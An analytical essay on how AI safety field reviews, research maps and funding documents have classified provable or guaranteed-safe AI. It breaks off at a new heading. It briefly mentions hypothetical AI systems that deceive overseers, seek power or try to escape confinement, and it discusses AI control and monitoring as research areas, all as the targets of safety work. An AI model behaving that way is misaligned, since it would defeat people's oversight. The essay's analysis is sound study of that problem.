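# How AI safety field reviews and funding calls have classified provable safety

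## What provable safety is and why it is hard to classify

Provable safety is research that seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. It belongs to AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm, including systems more capable than their users. In much of that field, researchers test a model, attack it, and patch the failures they find. Provable safety aims for guarantees that also cover cases nobody tested. Since 2024, many of its researchers have called their work guaranteed-safe AI.

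Outsiders mostly learn what AI safety research consists of from documents that classify it. Since 2023, a group of researchers has written a yearly shallow review of technical AI safety, spending an hour or two on each line of work, to help readers find out who is working on what. Academics, expert panels and consensus groups draw up research maps (taxonomies, surveys and lists of priorities) for policymakers, funders and newcomers. Funders publish calls for proposals that list the work they will pay for. These writers disagree about where provable safety belongs and whether to include it, in some cases because they disagree about its worth, but a good deal of the disagreement arises because the subject has unclear boundaries.

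### A proof about a speed limit

Formal methods are the branch of computer science that specifies systems mathematically and proves properties of them. The central activity is formal verification. In *Formal Verification*, a course at the Swiss university EPFL, Kuncak describes its goal as a rigorous proof that a computer system satisfies a specification.

A simple example is a car that must never exceed 30 metres per second. Its controller reads the speed once a second. In that time, the engine can add at most 2 metres per second, and wind and slope together can add at most 1 more. The controller may accelerate freely at 27 or below, but above 27 it brakes, which reduces the speed by 2. If the speed is 27 or less at one reading, it is at most 27 + 2 + 1 = 30 at the next. If it is above 27 but no more than 30, the next reading is at most 30 − 2 + 1 = 29. A car that starts from rest therefore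 stays within the limit at every reading, and also between readings if its speed changes steadily. This proof covers all of the infinitely many possible sequences of gusts and hills.

Testing cannot do this. In a tutorial on formal methods, Rushby estimates that testing can support failure rates only down to about 10⁻⁴, and calculates that supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ would take 114,000 years of testing. Proofs of the speed-limit kind do exist. Imandra, which makes a proof tool, has published a small one showing that a simulated vehicle in a changing crosswind never strays more than 3 units from its course. In *Towards formal verification of freeway traffic control*, Mitsch, Loos and Platzer verified a system that adapts cars' speeds to variable speed limits, and worked out which ranges of its design parameters are safe.

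The proof in the example depends on the number 1. On a hill that adds 4 metres per second every second, a car doing 30 will brake and still reach 32. The proof is still correct, but the road no longer matches its assumptions. Every proof about a physical system depends on assumptions in this way. Platzer and Quesel verified a model of European train control and found it safe only under stated conditions, for instance that each train can brake within the distance to the train ahead. Selvaraj, Krook and Ahrendt (2024) give the extreme case for automated driving, where the model allows obstacles to appear directly in front of the vehicle, so no controller can guarantee safety. The modeller has to rule such behaviour out, and whoever relies on the proof has to trust that choice.

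### The paper that named guaranteed-safe AI

The speed-limit proof has three parts: a description of how the car and the road behave, a statement of what the car must not do, and an argument that connects them. In May 2024, seventeen researchers proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) that advanced AI systems should come with the same three parts. The paper calls them a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable), and a verifier (which certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model).

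The formal definition is in an appendix. A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution so that it can also represent Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can put a probability on. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a permissible range. In the car example, m allows every gust up to 1 without assigning probabilities to them, ψ equals 1 when the speed never passes 30, and the proof shows that the value is 1.

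Such a guarantee is weaker in the real world, and the paper also quantifies by how much. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million and ten thousand steps, this bound is about 99%. "Guaranteed" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. Martinez Sune, answering a critic of the approach, stresses that it seeks a quantifiable bound on the probability of failure and does not depend on a failure rate of zero.

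The paper got attention partly because of who wrote it. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Joar Skalse, of Oxford, led the drafting. The six other core authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and nine more people contributed, most of them academic computer scientists. Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark say the project began at the AI safety summit at Bletchley, where they realised how similar their plans were. A workshop followed in Berkeley in April 2024. In *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, its organisers describe the participants as scientists who had "independently converged" on a family of approaches.

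The plans came before the family name, which matters for anyone who has to classify them. The paper lists seven central examples. Christian Szegedy wanted to translate the mathematical literature into machine-checkable form automatically and train a theorem prover on it. Sanjit Seshia and co-authors had set out fifteen principles for applying formal methods to systems with learned components. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed to build up from simple hardware with physics-based proofs of compliance, and Bengio proposed to train neural networks that estimate the probability of each of many theories about the world. The other three are Russell's provably beneficial AI, Jeannette Wing's trustworthy AI and Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI, which ARIA runs as a funding programme. People training a theorem prover and people designing a tamper-proof chip have very little in common day to day, but they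 want the same kind of assurance at the end.

Dalrymple and colleagues claim no novelty for the three-part design, which they trace to a problem-solving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961. They describe their aim as identifying a convergence and providing a taxonomy, so the paper is itself a classification. A reviewer who sorts research by aim will find the paper's grouping natural, but one who sorts by technique has good reason to split it up again.

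### Four things that share a vocabulary

Proof, specification and verification are words that several communities use, and writers on AI safety often run four different projects together.

Formal methods in general do not require AI, and most of the field's history, including the train-control proof, has not involved it. The heading "formal methods" on a research map may refer to the whole field or only to the part that deals with machine learning.

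Verifying a neural network itself means checking whether the trained network has some property. Researchers usually state the property in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, for example that no tiny change to an image alters its label. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the large literature on this as related work. Their own approach does not require anyone to understand the network's internals, because the guarantee holds if the verifier and world model together establish that the AI's output is acceptable.

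Verifying an AI's output means checking the code or plan it produces, rather than the network itself. For example, a language model writes a program, and a separate tool proves that the program meets its specification. This approach draws directly on the older field of program synthesis, which derives programs that are correct by construction.

Guaranteed-safe AI in the paper's sense adds a world model. According to the paper, verification without a world model can cover only relations between inputs and outputs. Adding one makes it possible to verify relations between inputs and *outcomes*, such as whether an action leads to a person being harmed.

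Keeping these apart helps in judging objections. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that proofs which treat a network's floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant, because floating-point arithmetic behaves differently. This objection applies to verifying networks but mostly not to guaranteed-safe AI, which can treat a large network as a black box. His other objection, that reality is partly unknown, does apply to guaranteed-safe AI, which depends on its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. This seems right, but an explicit assumption can still be false, as on the steep hill.

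Supporting one project does not mean supporting the others either. Nora Ammann, who coordinated the paper with Ben Goldhaber, has defended it against critics, but she defends only guaranteed-safe AI, as one specific use of formal methods, and does not argue for formal methods in AI safety generally.

However, the paper's own examples cross these lines. One of its eight sample applications is translating code from the programming language C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of certain vulnerabilities. The "world model" consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Most people would classify this as checking AI-written code. Another of the eight, which also fits the definition, is an AI agent that designs interventions to stabilise the climate, and here the world model has to capture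 the climate system.

Some approaches to provable safety fall outside the guaranteed-safe AI family. The paper that defines the family mentions one alternative, which is to extract a readable policy from a black-box system and prove things about that policy directly, with no separate world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is close to this family. It proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their environment and, as they learn, build a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse. A reviewer could justify classifying it under reinforcement learning, formal methods or guaranteed-safe AI.

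### Where proof shades into testing

The paper grades each component on a scale, by how much safety it would bring if it succeeded, so asking whether a project offers a proof does not settle whether it counts as provable safety.

| Component | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: verified abstractions of physical law; 5: none, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
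| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: natural language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic with learned components; 5: AI-written parts that humans audit | 6: hand-written and comprehensive; 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–3: ad hoc, standardised and randomised tests; 4–5: fuzzing | 6–7: search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 8: known bounds on what a finite search has missed; 9: sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof humans can read |

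The verifier's scale makes classification most difficult. Levels 4 and 5 are fuzzing, in which an automated tool feeds a system test inputs and adapts them to provoke a failure. The paper describes the black-box version as a form of automated red-teaming. This is ordinary testing that AI developers already do. Strong guarantees, according to the paper, require level 8, 9 or 10, but its definition of a guaranteed-safe system also accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", which levels 6 and 7 provide, and even "other comparable assurance".

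A level 6 tool would eventually cover every possible input if it never stopped. In practice, someone will stop it, perhaps after a week, without knowing how much remains uncovered. Tools provide that information only from level 8, so a week of running a level 6 tool gives the user little more than a good fuzzer would. The family therefore begins at level 6 according to the definition, but at level 8 if judged by the strength of the result. A team trying to get from fuzzing to coverage bounds could honestly describe its work as either red-teaming or verifier research.

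Both ends of the scale for world models lack a world model. At level 0 the designers have left their assumptions implicit, and at level 5 the specification holds in every possible world, so no world model is needed. A single system can also mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and loose ones of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues, who coined the term, place existing proposals along each scale and sort them into members, non-members and a borderline group that may qualify depending on details the proponents have not specified. Reviewers working quickly will likewise need a borderline group.

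### Three classifications and the kinds of omission

A writer sorting AI safety research has only a few ways to classify provable safety. One is to treat it as a separate agenda, with a named entry at the same level as, say, interpretability. The entry may be called "guaranteed-safe AI" or something similar, as long as it covers this work and little else.

Another approach is to put provable safety under a wider heading, such as formal methods or safety by design. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for instance, lists world models with formal guarantees under "Guaranteed safety by design", alongside verified program synthesis and the assembly of systems from verified parts. Readers can still find the work under a wider heading, but they can't easily tell how much of the category's money or staff is devoted to it.

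The remaining option is to omit provable safety, and different kinds of omission are easy to confuse. In an explicit exclusion, the writers state that they are leaving the work out or will not fund it. That is a judgement about the work, or at least about its fit with the document's purpose.

The lack of a named category matters much less when an open clause still admits the work. For example, a funder may list its topics and add that it welcomes other promising ideas. A researcher in provable safety may then apply, but has to spend part of the proposal arguing that the work belongs, which an applicant under a listed topic doesn't have to do. Such a call is open to provable safety but puts it at a disadvantage, so it would be wrong to count it as either closed or neutral.

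Finally, a review or funding call may describe the work under another name. A funder might ask for tools that check AI-written code against a specification without using the words "guaranteed safe". A search for that term would miss the call, even though a formal verification group would recognize its own research in it. Whether the call also covers guaranteed-safe AI depends on how much of a world model one requires, and Dalrymple and colleagues require very little in the code-translation example.

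## Provable safety as an agenda of its own in the yearly shallow reviews

All three shallow reviews list provable safety as a separate agenda, at the same level as debate or sparse coding. From year to year, though, the reviews differ in how many entries they give it, which heading they put it under and their estimates of how many people work on it.

A researcher who signs as Gavin wrote the first review in 2023, without funding, and called it "mostly just a big index". A group produced the second, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). Gavin's organisation, Arb Research, published the third, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), on 17 December 2025, covering the twelve months to the end of November. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026, but on that schedule none was due yet. One author told a commenter under the 2025 review that they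 are thinking of making it real-time instead of annual.

### Two plans become one entry

The 2023 review has two entries under "Galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions", a subheading of "Theory": Open Agency Architecture, which was Dalrymple's plan, and provably safe systems, which was Omohundro and Tegmark's. Gavin called the two closely related and hoped they would merge, which they did in the 2024 review. The table sets the entries side by side. For 2025 it also draws on *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, the entry's page on the review's website.

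| | 2023: Open Agency Architecture | 2023: Provably safe systems | 2024 | 2025: Guaranteed-Safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Theory | Theory | Control the thing | Safety by construction |
| Description | AI builds a world simulation that humans understand; people state preferences over future states; formal verification checks the AI against coarse preferences | Formal models of physical and social systems, precise guardrails, and a safety proof for every action an AI recommends | Both 2023 descriptions joined, with a looser idea of verification | AI generates outputs, such as code or control systems, with a quantitative guarantee that they comply with a specification and world model |
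| Target case | no such field | no such field | (nearly) worst-case | worst case |
| FTEs | 5? | 1?? | 10–50 | 10–100 |
| Funders | estate of Peter Eckersley; a future funder of Atlas Computing; the British state | unknown | UK government, Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Mila/CIFAR | reviewers stopped collating funding figures |
| Money | very roughly £50m | unknown | over $10m announced for 2023–4 | as above |
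| Named people | Dalrymple, Evan Miyazono, Daniel Windham | Omohundro, Tegmark | Bengio, Tegmark, Omohundro, Dalrymple, Skalse, Russell and three academics | Tegmark, Omohundro, Dalrymple, Skalse, Russell, Alessandro Abate, and five organisations |
| Outputs | several teams working out details | announcement of a plan | 3 | 5 |

Nearly every phrase in the 2024 description comes from one of the two older ones, and the reviewers warn that the result is "a multi-team agenda with some big differences". One difference, visible in the older descriptions, is whether the system searches for a plan. In Open Agency Architecture, AI helps to build a world model, people say which futures they prefer, and the system uses the model to search for a plan. In Omohundro and Tegmark's scheme, which needs no such search, some other AI proposes an action and has to attach a proof that the action stays inside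 the guardrails, and an automatic checker accepts or rejects it.

The merger also loosened the standard of proof. In 2023 Gavin wrote that the AI's adherence to preferences would be "formally" verified. The 2024 review omits "formally", and according to a footnote, verification here is often less strict than formal verification and may mean probabilistic checking. Probabilistic checking could include methods from across nearly all of the position paper's verifier scale.

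In all three years, the reviewers make almost the same remark, that the approach does not require anyone to solve ELK but does require solving ontology. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when it has an incentive to hide it. A verifier that compares the AI's output with a separate world model does not depend on what the AI believes, so it does not require ELK. But somebody has to write the world model in terms that match what people care about. This is easy for a car with a speed limit, but a rule that nobody may come to harm requires mathematical definitions of a person and a harm, which is presumably what the reviewers mean by ontology.

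The new 2025 description is close to the three-part definition in the May 2024 position paper. It no longer mentions people's preferences or planning, and it widens the range of outputs from actions to code and control policies. The wording is a little careless, because it has the AI system guarantee its own outputs, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues give that job to a separate verifier. The separation matters because a guarantee from the untrusted system itself would be worth very little.

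### What the staff and money figures can support

The staff estimates in the table rise from about six people to as many as 100 in two years, but they don't establish that the agenda grew that much. One of the 2023 figures has one question mark and the other has two. The 2024 entry added Bengio, Russell, Skalse and several academics whom neither 2023 entry had named, so part of the increase comes from a broader definition of the agenda. Only the upper end of the range changed between 2024 and 2025, and a community of 30 people in both years would fit both estimates.

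The 2025 band of 10–100 is at least typical for a mid-sized agenda. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives the same band to monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and 5–50 to AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of models that may be hostile. Post-training work at the large companies gets over 500.

The money figures can't be compared across years either. The 2023 figure, £50m, is a very rough guess at the "resources" behind Open Agency Architecture. The 2024 figure, $10m, is a minimum and covers only publicly announced funding in 2023–4. The two figures therefore don't show whether funding fell. There is no 2025 figure to compare.

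The listed outputs changed more clearly. In 2024 the reviewers listed two plans, the position paper and the programme thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI, and one piece of theory, Bengio's work on a "Bayesian oracle". The 2025 outputs include two benchmarks, which other researchers can run. SafePlanBench, by Martinez Sune and Tan Zhi Xuan, evaluates a guaranteed-safe approach for agents built on language models. The other, by thirteen authors including Tegmark, covers "vericoding", the synthesis of formally verified programs. The remaining titles include a report on a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop on the science of safe AI and an essay by Quinn Dougherty on formal methods. Benchmarks measure how well a method works and don't provide guarantees themselves, but adding them is a step from proposing an approach to testing it.

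The entry is now broad enough to include vericoding, which is program synthesis with barely any world model. The reviewers therefore evidently define the agenda as broadly as Dalrymple and colleagues do in their code-translation example.

### What the reviewers count as an agenda

All three reviews classify work by agenda, but the definition of an agenda has shifted. In 2023, Gavin required only that he had heard of the work and that at least one person had recently been doing it. He made no distinction between a huge laboratory, a lone researcher and a loose network, and he says the post maps work to clusters "1-1". This low bar allowed provably safe systems to get a full entry with an estimated staff of "1??".

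By 2024 the reviewers were calling the agenda "an odd unit", since an agenda can be larger than one team and one researcher can belong to several agendas. They add that it excludes exploratory research and anything else without a manifesto. Provable safety benefited from this because the position paper, which had seventeen authors, had just given it a manifesto. The same rule works against academics in formal verification who publish theorems but no manifesto, however relevant their results.

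In 2025, Arb Research explained more fully what counts as an agenda. An agenda spans several papers and organisations, which can be linked by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The methods within guaranteed-safe AI are hardly similar, but the aims are, and the workshop and joint paper show a sociological link. The reviewers can therefore defend the separate entry by their own standard.

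The 2025 review also describes its agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". Earlier lists were often organised around leaders and organisations. Entries in 2023 had names like "Redwood: control evaluations" and "Conjecture: Cognitive Emulation", and the two provable-safety entries were in effect Dalrymple's plan and Omohundro and Tegmark's plan. Arb Research does not explain the change, but the review's growth may be the reason. It went from about 200 links in 2023 to about 800 in 2025, after a systematic search of academic papers. Most people who write such papers follow no well-known leader, so a list built around leaders would have had no place for their work.

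For provable safety, the change is only half complete. The description no longer follows any one person's plan, and the entry now lists organisations such as ARIA and Atlas Computing alongside individuals, but the individuals are mostly the familiar ones. Four of the five outputs have twenty authors between them, and of those twenty the entry names only Tegmark. For questions about SafePlanBench, its author list is a better starting point than the names in the entry.

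### Theory, control, construction

Gavin described "Theory" in 2023 as "Figuring out what we need to figure out, and then doing that." The subheading about galaxy-brained solutions listed complete plans for safe advanced AI. It also included Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to build a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means to align them, and a proposal to have an AI work out its own objective from a fully formal definition. The placement suited the plans at the time. Open Agency Architecture's theory of change called for an "unprecedented" formalisation of physical situations and unprecedented formal verification.

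The 2024 review defined its heading "Control the thing" as predictably detecting and quashing misbehaviour. This fits Omohundro and Tegmark's gate, which lets only provably safe actions through, but it is a poor fit for building a trustworthy system from verified parts. The reviewers knew this, and under another heading, "Safety by design", they put a pointer to the parts of guaranteed-safe AI that involve world models and program synthesis. But they described that heading as figuring out how to avoid deep learning, which most guaranteed-safe AI does not do, so neither heading covered the whole agenda.

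In 2025 Arb Research replaced the top-level split between control and understanding with one between black-box and white-box safety. Black-box safety deals with the behaviour of current models, and white-box safety is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them. Guaranteed-safe AI fits neither category, so its entry had to move whatever the reviewers thought of it. It went under a new heading, "Safety by construction", for approaches that "try to get assurances about system outputs while still being scalable".

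The new heading is the most accurate of the three. It refers to assurance about outputs, which fits the paper because its method can treat a network as a black box, and it implies only an attempt at scale. But not everything under the heading fits its definition. One of the two other agendas there, brain-like AGI safety, aims to find the brain circuits behind human social instincts and perhaps adapt some of them for AI. That work may be valuable, but it offers no proof or other formal assurance about outputs.

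The benchmarks support the view that the field matured modestly as the reviews moved provable safety from theory to control and then to construction. The changes in heading alone are not evidence of this, because the last one followed from a reorganisation of the whole list, and Arb Research warns that its taxonomy is specific to the year.

### Related work in other entries

The 2024 reviewers remarked that much of the "juiciest" work had ended up under "Miscellaneous". They took this as a sign that their categories were wrong or that the subject doesn't suit a tree of categories. Two of the agendas under "Miscellaneous" are close to provable safety.

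The first, a programme of the NSF and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, pays academics to do roughly classical safety engineering on AI systems. It granted $18m in 2024. The provable-safety entry mentions it only by its initials, SLES, in a list of related work. Had the reviewers counted all of it as provable safety, the announced funding would have been at least $28m instead of $10m. Counting all of it would overstate the total, since the sample projects range from reinforcement learning with statistical guarantees to one described only as "Autonomous Vehicles". Even so, how the reviewers classified this programme probably affects the figure more than any error in the estimates does.

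The second is the work of Tegmark's research group, which aims to automatically extract what a network has learned, rebuild it in a form that people can formally verify, and use that in place of the opaque network. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this as an alternative to their own family of approaches. It is provable safety by any reasonable definition, and in 2024 it had its own staff estimate of 10 or more. Most of its listed outputs are interpretability papers, though, because the extraction has to come before the proofs. Tegmark is named in the provable-safety entry, but his group's work is listed elsewhere.

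The same review lists the Alignment Research Center (ARC) under "Theory", and the reviewers describe it as doing "mech interp plus formal verification". ARC's researchers try to turn explanations of how a network works into mathematical objects, called heuristic arguments, and to use these to predict when an unfamiliar input will produce strange behaviour. A heuristic argument is weaker than a proof, since new considerations can overturn it, but it may be available where a proof is not. The reviewers listed ARC with 1–10 people and $1.7m in funding. Assuming nobody is counted twice, the lowest staff estimates for all four entries add up to at least 31 people working on provable safety in the broad sense in 2024, three times the minimum for the main entry alone.

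Provable safety shares some people and funding with other agendas in the reviews. Russell's provably beneficial AI is one of the seven central examples in the position paper, but the 2024 reviewers list it under assistance games and reward learning, in a description that uses the phrase "provably beneficial systems". They name Russell and Skalse under both that agenda and provable safety. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has ARIA among its funders, and a footnote explains that she receives this funding for work on guaranteed-safe AI. Another entry, with half a full-time person, covers attempts to formalise the boundaries between agents and their environment, and it names Dalrymple among its people.

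The main change in 2025 was that Bengio's programme left the guaranteed-safe AI entry. The 2024 entry had listed him first among its people and his Bayesian oracle first among its outputs. Arb Research now gives his Scientist AI a separate, adjacent entry, described as powerful but non-agentic world models that keep track of their own uncertainty. One intended use is as a guardrail that double-checks the actions an untrusted agent proposes, which is close to the gatekeeper in the guaranteed-safe AI entry. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, remains on the guaranteed-safe AI list, although his own name does not. The case for separating the two is that Scientist AI relies for its safety on having no goals of its own rather than on a proof. Even so, the change makes the two years harder to compare, because the 2025 entry covers less.

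The 2025 review lists asymptotic guarantees as a separate agenda, under "Theory". Researchers there try to prove that a safety process would work in the limit, given enough good human data, training time and network capacity. They would use such proofs to strengthen safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy. The entry's theory of change opens with "Formal verification may be too hard", which suggests that the agenda exists partly because its researchers doubt that the provable safety agenda will succeed.

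The doubt is limited, because Dalrymple and colleagues also accept asymptotic guarantees, though theirs concern the verifier's search. Those in the 2025 entry concern the AI's training and oversight, which would produce a safe system given unlimited resources. Both kinds leave open how close a real system came to the limit. Arb Research lists asymptotic guarantees and Scientist AI on its website as related reading for guaranteed-safe AI, so readers can find the related work by following the links. Because the work is split across entries, no single entry shows how much of it aims at mathematical guarantees.

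### A scoring list by an interested party

Since 2024, the reviewers have listed, for most agendas, which of thirteen problems the agenda would help with if it succeeded. The list comes from a blog post that Dalrymple published in August 2023, as Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) acknowledges. The post's title describes it as a list of core problems "and how I hope to solve them". The reviewers therefore assess most agendas against a list that one of the leading proponents of guaranteed-safe AI wrote while presenting his own plan.

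The reviewers match guaranteed-safe AI to the same five problems in both years. They don't explain the matches, but most are easy to reconstruct. Human values are hard to specify, but a safety specification can rule out certain outcomes without describing everything people value. Goals learned in training may fail in new situations, and a proof can cover situations that never came up in training. A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, who would be safer checking a proof than judging a persuasive answer. A confined AI might try to escape, and a gatekeeper could block the attempt. The fifth problem is that a superintelligence may be too far beyond humans in ability for any meaningful negotiation over values, though presumably there is less to negotiate if the system has to prove its outputs safe.

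The list seems to favour its author's agenda slightly. Guaranteed-safe AI matches five problems, a high score, while sparse coding, a much larger interpretability agenda that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, matches three. The fifth problem looks especially favourable to guaranteed-safe AI, because the reviewers match only three agendas to it in 2025. But three of the five problems are the most widely shared on the list, with 24, 29 and 26 agendas. Other agendas score as well as guaranteed-safe AI, including a 2025 agenda that would align AI with real human practices and institutions. The reviewers assigned the matches themselves, and they call the problems "noncanonical".

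A bigger limitation is that the score rates an agenda by how much it would help "if it succeeded", ignoring its chance of success. An agenda that promises a great deal but has a one-in-a-hundred chance of delivering scores above one that will probably deliver something modest. This is a poor way to assess provable safety, because critics such as Hatfield-Dodds mostly accept that a guarantee would be useful but doubt that anyone can get one for systems that matter.

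The target case records how difficult a world the agenda is meant for. It needs the same caution, because a reader could easily mistake it for a rating of how well the approach would cope in that world. The reviewers took it from a scheme by the researcher Richard Ngo. In the optimistic case, models' written reasoning is faithful and dangerous abilities come late. In the worst case, systems widely seek power and deceive their overseers from the start. Provable safety targets the worst case because a sound proof holds even if the system that produced the output is hostile.

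Ngo's scheme also sorts agendas by approach. In 2024 the reviewers labelled provable safety "cognitive", which they define as understanding the algorithms inside a model. That label is hard to defend, because provable safety was designed to avoid needing that understanding. The other options were engineering, behavioural work, and mathematics or philosophy. The last would have been closer, though the reviewers define it as providing concepts for the other approaches, which is a poor description of what a verifier does.

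### Ammann's correction and the listed critics

The 2024 review includes, in a footnote, an objection from Nora Ammann, who coordinated the position paper. The entry described eliciting people's preferences over future states. Ammann prefers to define which possible states are safe and which are unsafe, and would sometimes list only the unsafe ones. This requires much less than a preference ordering, which has to rank arriving early against saving fuel. The specification "never above 30" keeps the car within the limit without settling that choice. Ammann describes this more modest aim as "not ambitious intent alignment".

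Her second point was about the world model, which the entry called a detailed simulation. She replied that the formal model is declarative, "not a model that you have to run forward". A declarative model states what must be true of every course of events, so a verifier can reason from it directly, whereas running a simulation many times amounts to testing one course of events after another. The speed-limit proof used a declarative model, and nobody had to simulate a drive. If the approach did rely on simulation, it would lose most of its advantage over testing. The 2024 text left the wording above the footnote unchanged. The 2025 description mentions neither preferences nor simulation.

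In 2023 Gavin's field for critiques listed the writer Zvi Mowshowitz as a critic of provably safe systems and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as a critic of Open Agency Architecture. A commenter objected that Soares's text was not a critique and suggested moving it to an overview section. Judging by Soares's own description, the commenter is clearly right. Soares had introduced the text as an attempt to distil a fragment of Dalrymple's plan and had added a note that he was "simply attempting to regurgitate the idea". In 2024 the link was still listed as a critique, and the commenter posted the same complaint again.

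The other dispute was about a remark by Adam Gleave, who works at the safety organisation FAR. A commenter asked the 2024 reviewers to drop it because it lacked detail and was "mostly just vibes". By the commenter's account, Gleave was unconvinced that the ambitious versions of guaranteed-safe AI are tractable and thought that the Bayesian oracle paper glossed over the hard parts of the problem, but gave reasons for neither view. One reviewer answered that the remark came from someone contributing to the project and was worth keeping. As a compromise, the reviewers added a footnote crediting a reader called Satron with the observation that the remark lacks concrete criticism.

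Keeping Gleave's remark was reasonable, since an informed person's doubt is some evidence even without an argument, and the footnote tells readers how much to expect. But the field gave a poor idea of the case against provable safety. It listed the Soares link, which is a sympathetic summary, and Gleave's unexplained doubt, although objections with reasons, such as the one about floating-point arithmetic, were available.

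For 2025, Arb Research searched for critiques more systematically, through citations, links from other posts and manual searches, but concedes that its coverage is "likely severely lacking". One reader reported that the entry on AE Studio, a consultancy with its own safety research, listed three outputs with working links but invented titles, and a critique that did not exist, with "example-critique" in its web address. The reader, who described the listed research as "our work", suspected that a language model was responsible. The authors told another commenter that they had written the review entirely themselves. In their notes on method, they say they used language models for narrow tasks such as extracting titles and sorting links.

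## Provable safety under wider headings in research maps and expert surveys

The shallow reviews give provable safety its own entry because they divide the field by agenda. Most other research maps divide it by stage of engineering, kind of solution or organisation, and usually place provable safety under a wider heading.

### Headings from engineering

Verification was a main heading on one of the earliest maps of the field. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides both short-term and long-term computer science research on robust AI into verification, validity, security and control. The article first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and formed the basis of an open letter that collected over 8,000 signatures.

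Russell and colleagues define verification as "how to prove that a system satisfies certain desired formal properties". Researchers had already checked seL4, a complete operating-system kernel, against a formal specification, and Russell and colleagues hope to verify AI designs in a similar way, by combining guarantees about individual components. They also raise a harder, long-term problem: verifying an AI that modifies itself. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system can't establish in the obvious way that another system like it is reliable, so an AI can't simply prove that its successor is trustworthy.

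Validity, the neighbouring heading, covers whether a proof's assumptions and requirements are the right ones. Russell and colleagues write a verification theorem in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". In the speed-limit example, φ is the cap on wind and slope, and ψ is the limit of 30. A correct theorem can still lead to a bad result if φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. They add that nobody can verify the specification itself, because "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to check it against.

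Guaranteed-safe AI therefore falls under two of the 2015 headings, verification for its proof and validity for its world model and specification. Russell and colleagues suggested that, when the designer knows the environment only partly, one could verify that the system acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids modelling the real environment. Nine years later, Russell and Tegmark were core authors of a paper that made a world model central to its approach.

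*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same engineering vocabulary to organise its priorities, which grew out of international meetings in April 2025 and May 2026. It divides the development of trustworthy systems into specification and validation, design and implementation, and verification. It begins with a remark from 1994, which Russell and colleagues had also quoted, that society will reject autonomous agents unless someone has a credible way of making them safe.

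Provable safety is harder to find in the 2026 edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* than in the 2025 edition, which had a heading for it, "Guaranteed safety by design". The overview of the 2026 chapter still mentions world models with formal guarantees and verifiable program synthesis as ways of designing a system, but none of the seven subsections on design covers them. The 2026 edition discusses provable safety in the part on verification, in a short subsection called "Quantitative verification of safety properties", between red-teaming and interpretability.

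That subsection covers techniques that put "quantitative bounds on the likelihood of certain behaviors", in the hope of providing assurance like that for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Bengio and colleagues mention proofs about AI-written code, the software that surrounds a model, and measures to contain the model. They give world models half a sentence, describing them as "verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment". The treatment is modest because they judge that current methods can't provide strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems (the most capable ones), although continued work may help.

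The text gives provable safety little space, presumably because a document with over 100 contributors from 13 countries will focus on methods that many of them already use. Lack of sympathy can't explain it, since Bengio, Russell and Tegmark all sit on the steering committee. The advice for policymakers is affected too. Its priorities for cyber misuse include harder tests of AI's hacking abilities and faster patching, but not formal verification, even though software proven to lack certain vulnerabilities would be an obvious defence.

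### In company with theory and long shots

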